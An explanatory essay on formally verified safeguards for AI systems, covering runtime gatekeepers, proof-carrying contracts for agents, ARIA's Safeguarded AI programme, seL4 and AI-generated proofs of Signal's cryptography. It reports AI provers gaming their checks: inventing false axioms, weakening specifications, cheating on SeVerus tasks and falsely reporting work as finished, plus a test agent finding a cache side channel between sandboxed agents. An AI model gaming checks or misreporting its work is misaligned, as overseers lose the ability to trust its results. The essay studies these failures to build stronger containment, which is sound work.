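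Commands to a machine are harder to judge, because there is often no test of whether, for example, an aircraft's rudder movement is "correct". But engineers may be able to check whether a simpler controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards, and reject the command if it couldn't. This design is called the Simplex architecture. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second controller, using control laws from the older 747, can handle. Sha describes these laws as simple and well understood after more than 25 years of use, which is a weaker basis for trust than a formal proof. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) adapted the design for industrial equipment because verifying all of the control software is often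 impractical.

### From proposal to release

The original Simplex design needs a backup controller that has been proved safe, which can be very hard to build for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by checking a complete escape plan at every step. Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall 70 metres away, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second.

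1. The AI proposes keeping the same speed for one more second.
2. A second program, which can also be unproved, extends the proposal into a full plan, which is to keep the speed for a second and then brake until the car stops. This plan is the certificate.
3. The checker works out where the plan leads. The car covers 20 metres in the first second and another 40 while braking, so it stops after 60 metres, before it reaches the wall.
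4. The checker releases the first command and stores the rest of the plan, which is to brake, as the fallback.

A second later the wall is 50 metres away, and the AI makes the same proposal. The new plan would again need 60 metres, so the checker rejects it and carries out the stored one. The car stops 10 metres from the wall. The car also follows the stored plan if the AI crashes or the checker runs out of time.

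Mehmood and colleagues prove in a few lines that a system that starts with a safe plan stays safe, whatever the AI and the second program do. At every step, the checker either replaces its stored plan with another that it has shown to be safe, or carries out the next command in the plan it already has, so it always has a safe plan. The trusted base still includes the checker and the model of the car, which here assumes dry roads and a stationary wall. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of the aircraft collide without the checks, but with them the aircraft stay 1,500 feet apart.

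A checker that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so the paper includes a second theorem, which shows that the AI keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to escape, the second program always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real checkers have to allow for uncertainty, so they will sometimes override a safe command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the two designs as rival schools of thought. One relies mostly on proofs about the backup controller and its monitor, while the other needs no proof of the backup controller.

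*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) uses "gatekeeper" more broadly, for a whole workflow in which AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification, another AI searches for a proof, and a verified checker determines whether a finished controller may be put into use. Dalrymple would limit the AI modelling assistants to roughly human level, but the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable. Checking every action while the system runs is one option within this workflow. It avoids the need to prove anything about the whole network in advance, but the checker must be fast enough to keep up with the system.

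### Code that carries its proof

The gatekeeper's other precursor comes from operating systems research. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents proof-carrying code, a way to run untrusted code safely inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a single bad write to memory can corrupt everything else. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read or change. A fixed procedure then turns the program's instructions into a logical statement that none of them breaks the policy. The program's author must prove this statement and attach the proof, which the kernel checks before running the program. If an attacker alters the code, the proof will pass the check only if the altered code still obeys the policy.

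Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further checks. Finding a proof took thousands of times longer, 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help, according to Lee (1996). The filters had no loops, which made the proofs easier. They considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use, and AI provers could now take over that work.

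Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the method to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and payments. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent runs in a sealed environment called the Airlock, where it can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. For every tool call, the Airlock computes the condition that must hold for the call to comply with the contract. The agent must supply a Lean proof of that condition before the call runs.

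In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and get a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected | The hotel has no qualifying rating |
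| Get the Belvedere rated, twice | Accepted | Both requests return the same rating, 5 |
| Book the Aurora, rated 8, for €900 | Accepted | Spending stays within the budget |
| Send the passport to an address from a malicious email | Rejected | The address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the agency's €300 fee before the visa is granted | Rejected | The job is not finished |

The Airlock cannot detect the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email, but it doesn't need to. In both cases, the agent would have to prove a false statement, so it cannot produce a valid proof.

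The contract also covers combinations of actions. Each proof must show that the running total of payments, including fees, stays within the budget, though the contract sets no limit on any single payment. A DNA synthesiser could check a customer's whole order history in the same way.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and provide a Lean version of the proof. The guarantee requires that the tools behave as their models describe and that the agent has no other way to affect whatever the contract protects. The contract can also be wrong, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The hotel ratings come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree to accept them, so a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model. The paper leaves practical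 evaluation to later work, so nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs in time or how much this would cost.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which an agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a formal policy. The scheme is meant for settings where many agents from different developers interact.

### A certificate that limits a probability

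A payment either exceeds a budget or it doesn't. Physical systems are often less predictable, so a certificate may have to limit a probability instead. Suppose that every minute the level in a tank rises by 1 with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 with probability 2/3. The process ends if the tank is empty, and the tank overflows at level 10. To limit the chance of an overflow, we can give each level x a danger score:

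V(x) = 2ˣ / 2¹⁰

The score is 1 at level 10, halves with each level below that, and is never negative. Its expected value after the next step is the same as its value now:

(1/3) × V(x + 1) + (2/3) × V(x − 1) = (2/3) × V(x) + (1/3) × V(x) = V(x)

If the tank starts at level 1, its score is 2/1024, and the average score stays at 2/1024 however long the process runs (treating the level as fixed once it reaches 0 or 10). Let p be the chance that the tank has overflowed by some later time. An overflowed tank has a score of 1, so those cases contribute p to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So p is at most 2/1024, or about 0.2%. This holds for every later time, so the chance that the tank ever overflows is also at most 2/1024.

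The exact chance, p, is about half that. The process eventually ends either at level 10, with a score of 1, or at level 0, with a score of 1/1024. The average final score is therefore p + (1 − p)/1024 = 2/1024, so p = 1/1023. The certificate is less precise because it leaves out the small score of an empty tank. Finding the formula for V is the hard part, but anyone can then check the certificate with one line of algebra.

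The same certificate can be used to control an AI. Suppose the AI operates the inlet valve, and each setting gives a probability q that the level will rise in the next minute. The expected score after that minute is (1/2 + 3q/2) × V(x), which is no higher than V(x) if q is at most 1/3. A gatekeeper that allows only these settings keeps the chance of an overflow below 0.2% for the whole run, whatever strategy the AI follows. A setting with q = 1/2 would raise the expected score by a quarter, so if the AI proposes one, the gatekeeper rejects it and closes the valve.

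This is much stronger than limiting the risk of each action separately, because small risks add up over many actions. But the certificate still depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the level rises with probability 0.4 when the model says 1/3, the chance of an overflow is about 0.9%, more than four times the proved limit.

### Certificates from a neural network

Mathematicians call a quantity like V, whose expected value never increases, a supermartingale. A related kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles down, as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it stops. Nobody could hope to write such a function by hand for a power grid with a neural controller.

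Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (the 2026 thesis that replaced Dalrymple's) suggests training a neural network to serve as the function. A checker looks for states in which the function breaks a required condition, and the next round of training uses these counterexamples to correct it. Once the checker proves that no counterexamples remain, the function is a valid certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

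Ammann argues that such certificates take much less work to check than to find. But the checker must still prove that the conditions hold in every state, and if the states are continuous, this is the same kind of problem that network verifiers solve. The certificates in the VNN-COMP tasks are for simple controllers with a handful of inputs, while a national grid has far more quantities to track.

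A model can also learn to attach a certificate to an answer. Among the works that Ammann recommends is *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. The model answers 21 and adds the numbers 7 and −3. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that

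7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 21 and cannot be larger. A wrong answer cannot pass this check, whichever model it comes from. Training can make a model likely to find the right answer and its proof, but it cannot guarantee that it always will. The harder limitation is that few questions people ask have answers that a short calculation can confirm.

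### Where there is something to check against

Like Ammann, Dalrymple wants to start in fields that experts understand and that chaos does not dominate. His 2024 thesis adds that the field should already have a controller to compare the new one with, and that a lack of trust should be the reason it doesn't use AI.

Power grids fit this description well. A project described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries by letting AI systems make local decisions. According to the university, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this technique. Industrial control also fits because engineers often know the safe ranges for pressure and temperature.

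Finding a fallback can be harder than writing the specification. The car in the example can stop, but shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, so the grid's backup controller has to keep the power on. Fallbacks are often easier to find for software agents, because not sending a payment or not installing a program usually leaves things as they were.

Dalrymple would want to prove, for example, that the probability of the AI harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing is below one in 10,000. For a grid, engineers can model both what happens if the AI acts and what happens if it does nothing. For an AI that gives medical or personal advice, they would need to model how the reader would respond to each possible reply and what the reader would have done without one. A gatekeeper can check that a message goes to an approved address, but nobody has a formula for whether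 the message is misleading. The parties could let a fixed AI model judge that, as in the hotel example. But then the guarantee would cover only that model's verdict, and an AI that is good at persuading people may also be good at persuading the judge.

In open-ended research, a gatekeeper can keep an AI researcher within its budget and away from dangerous equipment, but to block dangerous discoveries it would need a description of them before anyone has made them. Checking each action therefore suits systems with narrow powers much better than general-purpose assistants, although it could still limit which tools those assistants use.

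### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) budgeted £59 million for a programme to build gatekeepers for real industries. Dalrymple, its first director, published the programme's thesis in February 2024. He wanted to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that AI systems with safety proofs could not compete with those without them, and that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. Each part of the programme addressed one claim. The first would build a modelling language and a proof checker, the second would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results.

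The plan was to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's more ambitious goal was for the leading developers to agree to use frontier AI only with such guarantees. He thought they might agree if the approach could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

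By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, including the Oxford grid project. The machine-learning part was to give £18 million to a single non-profit, but ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without the programme. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop.

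ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. The applications work was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

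In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that any capable AI could use to produce proofs. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first target is cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and a precedent in HACMS, an American military project that produced verified software for vehicles. The programme ends in late 2027.

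Neither reason is a technical failure of gatekeepers, and faster progress in AI helps with the search for proofs. But ARIA had hoped to use the cancelled part to show that a learned controller with a proved safety limit could outperform controllers without one, and the programme no longer has a dedicated project to test that claim. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among possible later applications, and leaves open whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027.

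The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. A second opened on 4 September, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. According to the autumn version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency wants teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the proving. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they produce. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way, and it may make no awards in some rounds.

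## Proving the software around the model

A gatekeeper is useless if the AI can bypass it. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee for contracts holds only if the agent has no route to the outside world except the approved tools, and ordinary software must enforce that restriction.

The software around a model includes the operating system, which keeps programs apart and controls which memory, files and devices each one can use. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code without touching the rest of the machine. A network filter decides which outside computers the agent can contact, and a permission system decides which accounts and tools it can use. Cryptography protects the signatures on approved orders and can keep a stolen copy of a model unreadable.

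People can specify much of this software precisely. For the network filter, one could require that

for every packet p that leaves the sandbox, destination(p) is on the approved list

Like the rule against printing listed DNA sequences, this rule needs no world model. But it doesn't restrict what the AI sends to approved destinations, so it is only a partial safeguard.

*summary software and proof*, an unsigned set of notes, describes the full ambition as a stack with a proof for every layer: permissions, containers (a common kind of sandbox), system calls, the Linux kernel and the hardware. According to the notes, the infrastructure to build this does not exist yet. The best-known software proofs are about cryptographic libraries, kernels and compilers, which the notes describe as the easiest software to specify.

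### Twenty person-years for one small kernel

The designers of the operating-system kernel seL4 kept it tiny by running device drivers and file systems outside it as ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows.

The kernel's proof uses a technique called refinement. The specification leaves some details open. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, while the C code searches a particular queue and picks a particular program. The proof shows that if the code and the specification start in matching states and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step that leaves them in matching states again. By induction, the code can never reach a state that the specification rules out, so if the specification never lets a program write to memory without permission, the code never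 does either.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, a figure that *Pre-QED* also uses. That comes to 2.3 person-years for every 1,000 lines of code, or 1.3 without the roughly nine person-years spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years, so proving it correct took about nine times as much work.

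Besides producing a proof, the verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing had already found. But the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct.

Most AI agents run on Linux, which has more than 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate, proving all of it would take about 69,000 person-years. Much of Linux is drivers that a given machine doesn't need, but proving even a hundredth of the code would take about 690 person-years. So until recently, people who wanted verified systems looked for designs in which very little code needed a proof.

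CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. This removes one of the assumptions that the seL4 team had to make. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the work took six years. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them, but those in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

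### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs help against attackers. In its HACMS programme, engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. They used seL4 to divide the helicopter's computer into partitions that could communicate only in approved ways.

Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), in *Quanta Magazine*, describes a 2015 test in which DARPA had a team of professional hackers attack the aircraft. The hackers had six weeks and started with access to a partition that ran something inessential, such as the camera. They could do what they liked inside that partition, but they never got out of it or disrupted the flight.

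Six weeks without a break-out has the limits of any test result, but it agrees with the proof, and the hackers had an advantage that real attackers would rarely have.

Only some of the helicopter's software had to be verified, and AI developers could use the same design. A developer could put an agent in one partition, with its own unverified copy of Linux, and assume that the agent will take over everything there. The network filter and the permission system would run in other partitions. Only the kernel and those few small programs would need proofs, which at seL4's rate would take tens of person-years rather than tens of thousands. The proofs would still depend on someone setting up the partitions correctly, since even a flawless kernel would enforce a rule that gave the agent access to everything.

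### Signal's cryptography, down to the machine instructions

Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof on 10 November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol for encryption.

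Part of what the agents had to prove concerns stolen keys. Signal changes its keys throughout a conversation. In a simplified version, the app computes each key from the previous one with a function H that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse:

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), k₄ = H(k₃)

Someone who steals k₃ can calculate k₄ but not k₂, so earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages as well, the two phones regularly mix in fresh secrets that the thief doesn't have. This doesn't help if the thief still has access to one of the phones, so a precise specification has to state what the attacker can do and when.

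ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. Researchers and a mix of AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs. Other agents audited the codebase and picked out about 1% of it for people to review again, and Lean checked the rest.

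The agents also had to describe the machine that runs the program. According to Tom's Hardware, they wrote Lean definitions of a 64-bit Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. They produced 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled program. The total is 6.5 million lines, although the summary of DeepMind's own announcement gives only "over three million".

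The proof is about the compiled program, so a compiler bug that broke one of the security properties would have made the proof fail. CompCert removes the same risk with a single proof that the compiler is correct for every program.

| Part of the system | How the proof treats it |
|---|---|
| Starting a conversation, and changing its keys | Proved to give secrecy and authentication, and to limit the damage from certain thefts of keys |
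| The compiler | Nobody has to trust it |
| The specifications, and the description of the processor and Linux | Trusted |
| Low-level cryptographic routines | Assumed to do what their written contracts state |
| The rest of the app, and the phone | Left out |

Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and machine description at about 26,000 lines. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. Lean cannot do the job of reviewing these lines, and a person who could check 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once.

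The researchers tested the specifications by putting two old bugs, which Signal had already fixed, back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This rules out the worst kind of faulty specification, one that any program would satisfy. But two known bugs are a small sample, and testing them cannot show what the specifications omit. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a malicious version of the app with extra code that copies people's messages. The proof probably wouldn't catch that, because the cryptography would still work as specified.

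The project took four weeks, and Kohli and Chaudhuri say that such work has historically taken expert teams years. Those four weeks are calendar time, so comparing them with seL4's 20 person-years would require knowing how many people worked on Signal and how much computing the agents used. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose the cost.

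DeepMind also had a head start. In April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean had launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that earlier verification of smaller parts of the code had helped them. They found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed, which means that the proof was about code written with unusual care. Chaudhuri told *Wired* that the method is a long way from scaling to all the world's software.

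### What half a day and $467 paid for

Inc. Russia reported that Chuyue Sun and colleagues had used AI to verify Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, and that the same job had previously taken three specialists five months.

The half-day and the $500 are right, but the job was smaller. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified curve25519-dalek, a library of arithmetic routines that Signal uses. They did not prove anything about how Signal exchanges keys or protects messages. A typical theorem states that the routine for adding two numbers a and b gives the right answer:

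value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod P

Here P is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Numbers this large don't fit into one 64-bit unit of memory, so the program stores each in several pieces and carries between them, as people do when they add on paper. A mistake in a rare carry could affect so few inputs that random tests would almost never find it.

DeepMind's proof assumes that low-level routines meet their contracts, so the two projects look complementary. Someone would have to show that the contracts match before combining their proofs, because Sun's team used Verus to prove properties of Rust source code, while DeepMind's agents used Lean to prove properties of compiled code.

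People first gave Sun's system, CryptoProver, the contracts for the library's public functions, a collection of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts, and the order in which to prove things. The collection included 48 axioms, which are statements that Verus accepts without proof. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $466.99. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also finished, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

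Sun and colleagues say that the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable. CryptoProver's 11.4 hours exclude the human work done beforehand, and the five months are how long the earlier project lasted, not hours worked. They also developed their method on the same library, so it may do worse on others. They still expect a large saving in human effort, and the difference is so large that correcting for these problems seems unlikely to eliminate it. Even if the preparation had taken one person a month, the earlier project could have taken up to 15 person-months, since three specialists worked on it for five months.

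The $467 also leaves out the cost of the failures that taught the team how to do it. In an earlier series of runs, which took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent had to replace 1,178 missing proofs and reported that it had verified 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, ten of which were false. Under one false axiom, any string of bytes was the correct compressed form of any point on the curve, which made it easy to prove that the compression routine works. Another five proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

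The agent's instructions had forbidden both. The only rule it never broke was one that a program enforced, so the team wrote programs to enforce the others. Eight automatic checks now reject any round of work in which the agent weakens a specification, adds an axiom, breaks another module or looks for the original proof in the project's history. Started afresh, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been able to do the work without breaking the rules.

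For comparison, the team ran the model without these checks and the other tools they had built. The run ended after seven and a half hours and $1,117 with a message that the work was finished, but seven errors remained. In this experiment, at least, the software that checked the agent's work mattered as much as the agent's skill at proofs.

Sun and one of her co-authors, Clark Barrett, have a commercial interest in the result. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Barrett co-founded &Truth, which sells AI verification, and that Sun has since joined it. However, anyone can rerun the proof, which is a better safeguard than most company announcements offer.

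### Other proofs by AI

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes a similar project by a team led by Microsoft. It covers 16,700 lines of Rust, nearly twice as much code as seL4. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, or about 14 for every line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. AI agents write proofs on their own, but experts still have to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and the company's cloud service.

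Slides from Lean contain one of the few direct estimates of time saved. A team using AI verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, and estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, that is a speedup of about four to five times. The speedup is partly a guess, because nobody did the work without AI, but it is far smaller than the ratio between half a day and five months, and may be closer to what a team would experience over a whole project.

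Individual proofs have become cheap. *SeVerus* (2026) tests AI agents on proofs about Rust programs, with a budget of $5 for each attempt. On tasks where the agent had to rebuild at least 16 intermediate results, a successful attempt by one agent, Sol, typically cost $1.94 and took 11 minutes of thinking. Another agent, Luna, took 48 minutes but cost only $0.49, because its developer charges about one-eighteenth as much for the text it reads. Luna solved nearly as many tasks as Sol, including six that Sol never solved within its budget, so a cheaper model given more time can be as useful as a better one for this kind of work.

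Both agents also tried to cheat, for example by putting helper results outside the part of the program they were allowed to change. A checking program flagged 72 of Sol's attempts and 138 of Luna's. After the warning, Sol found real proofs in 67 of its flagged cases and Luna in 101. Only three submissions passed verification but failed the final check for cheating.

Benchmark scores are now so high that they are a poor guide to performance on harder work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a claim by the company Harmonic that its system solved 96.8% of VERINA, a benchmark for verified programming. The problems in such a benchmark come with a clear statement of what to prove, but a real project has to supply its own.

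*Pre-QED* tries to supply some of it automatically. Its agents worked on 239 entry points (places where other programs can call a library) in 123 libraries, producing machine-checked proofs and finding hundreds of bugs. The hard part was specifying how a program is supposed to use each library. For example, a program must use a file-reading library in the order open, read, close. A test that reads a file after closing it will crash the library, but the test is at fault. But if a specification rules out too many sequences of calls, a proof can miss real bugs. The agents therefore work out the permitted orders from the code and its documentation and write them in a formal language for statements about time. One such rule might be "after a close, no read until the next open".

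Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, goes further and leaves nearly everything to agents, including the choice of what to specify. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the theorems because anyone can confirm a bug by running the program, whereas theorems that no person chose may not be useful.

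There is less to report about kernels, which matter more for containing an AI. Sun and colleagues mention KVerus, which generates proofs about real kernel code and tracks how its parts depend on each other. Proving parts of a kernel is a good start, but the guarantee that mattered on the helicopter covered the whole kernel. Cryptographic code is in some ways easier to verify, because a published standard usually specifies what each routine should calculate. A kernel manages many programs at once, and the seL4 team had to work out for themselves what it should guarantee.

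### Objections from people who verify and test software

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security if they let AI write the specifications as well as the proofs, according to Inc. Russia. DeepMind's researchers seem to agree, since they had experts review every specification and say they don't want AI to produce both the goals and the proofs without human control.

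Expert review doesn't always work either. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptographic library whose makers had said that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The company says it found three. One was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The other two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. This is one side's account of a public dispute. But if specialists can make mistakes when they translate ML-KEM's detailed official standard, they will presumably make more when they specify a sandbox or a permission system, which usually has no standard to translate.

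Will Wilson, who runs the software testing company Antithesis, says that it spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code through its own tests. He also says that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. Wilson has a reason to say this because he sells the alternative, but his experience fits what happened with Lean's runtime and Bentley's binary search. It is a good argument for testing verified software but a weaker one against proof, because the remaining defects may be fewer and in places people know to check, such as the specification and the unverified parts. To settle the question, we would need to know how many defects the proof removed, a figure the seL4 team could give for its own proof (144).

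AI-written proofs can also be sloppy. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, by people who have written a lot of formal code, argues that enthusiasts wrongly assume formal code cannot be sloppy. A checker accepts any valid proof, however clumsy. The theorem still holds, but a clumsy proof can make the program harder to change later.

### When the program changes

Software around an AI system changes all the time, and a proof covers only the version it was written for. In one bad case, Klein and colleagues changed less than 5% of the kernel's code to add a new way for programs to reply to one another, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. Five per cent of the kernel is about 435 lines, so the repair took at least 2.3 person-years per 1,000 changed lines, as much effort per line as the original project, including work on its tools. Simpler changes took much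 less effort because they affected fewer of the facts that the rest of the proof relied on.

Even a company as large as Apple has to be cautious about updating a cryptographic library it has verified, because the checks take so long, according to Inc. Russia. That may be tolerable for cryptography, which changes slowly, but it would be a serious problem for an AI company that gives its agents new tools every few weeks.

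AI will probably make proofs much cheaper to maintain in some cases. Suppose an engineer makes the addition routine in a cryptographic library faster. The contract stays the same, since the routine must still add numbers correctly. An agent can write a new proof overnight, and nobody needs to read it. If an agent can prove the entire library for a few hundred dollars, a team could even replace the whole proof after each change.

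A new feature, by contrast, needs a new specification. If developers let an agent make payments for the first time, somebody has to decide which payments are acceptable, write that down, and check that it fits with the existing rules, because the old specification doesn't cover payments. An agent can draft the new specification, but people have to review it, for the reasons Andronick and Klein give. Upkeep therefore comes to take little work when developers change only how a program does its job, but it still takes a lot when they change what the program is supposed to do.

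Even the easier case is not yet well tested. Sun and colleagues call it a pressing open question whether people can maintain their generated proofs as the library evolves. Their proof was less than half as long as the human one, which is encouraging. But no person could read DeepMind's 6.5 million lines, so agents will have to repair them after any future change to the compiled program.

### Where the work has gone

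Writing seL4's high-level specification took about four person-months, out of a project of more than 20 person-years. It was a small share of the work because the proof required so much effort. DeepMind's researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they spent most of their effort on specifications.

If specifications still take four months while the proof shrinks from 20 years to four weeks, they will account for most of the work even though the total has fallen by more than 95%. That would be an enormous improvement for software like seL4, which has a small and stable job. A developer could afford proofs for a kernel, a network filter and a signature checker, and would spend most of the budget on experts who read specifications.

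The work needed for larger software is harder to predict, because nobody knows how the size of a specification grows with the program. The compiled Signal library needed about 26,000 trusted lines, but much of that describes the processor and Linux, and other projects could reuse it. DeepMind plans to publish its specifications and proofs, which would make this reuse possible. The parts that are specific to each program will need their own reviewers, and few people can both read formal specifications and understand how an AI agent might abuse a permission system. Using AI to write many proofs in parallel would not give these experts more time to review specifications.

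## Making sure the proof describes the system that runs

Even with a correct specification and a valid proof, a developer can run a different system from the one the proof describes. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the flaw had disappeared from Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but no new version came out at the time. Someone who verified the corrected source in March would have proved a true theorem, but web servers were still running older versions with the flaw.

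A mismatch can also arise in the compiler, the processor, the settings, the network's weights, the tools an agent may use, or other software it can reach.

### The compiled program and the processor

A proof about the compiled program, like those DeepMind's agents produced for Signal, does not depend on the compiler being correct. It still depends on the description of the processor, which a chip with a design fault may not match. Such a description is also harder to get for a language model, because most of the calculation runs on graphics processors, whose makers do not fully document their machine instructions.

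Most descriptions also leave out side channels such as timing, power use and heat, which another program may be able to measure. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a computer and must not communicate. Computer scientists call the property they need noninterference:

for every two runs that differ only in what A does, B observes the same things

If B's observations include only its own memory and files, an engineer may be able to prove this. But B may still learn something about A by timing its own work, because A can slow down parts of the processor that they share. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents found such a channel in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. A proof can rule this channel out only if the model includes the cache and B's observations include time. Few manufacturers publish enough about timing for an engineer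 to build such a model, so it is often easier to give each agent its own processor.

### Tying a certificate to weights and hardware

A certificate for a neural network covers one set of weights. To identify them, a developer can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The certificate can therefore include the fingerprint of the weights, and the developer can set the computer to load only weights that match it.

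Customers may want evidence that the computer really does this. Some chips can provide it through a procedure called remote attestation.

1. The customer sends the machine a new random number.
2. The chip, or software whose fingerprint the chip has already recorded, calculates the fingerprints of the program, settings and weights in use.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints and the random number with a secret key.
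4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprints with those in the certificate.

The random number stops the machine from reusing an answer from when it was running the right model. Ammann suggested this kind of hardware for tying a proof to a machine. Trusting it requires trusting that nobody has extracted the key. Attestation also shows only what the machine loaded, so the fingerprints may stay the same if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug.

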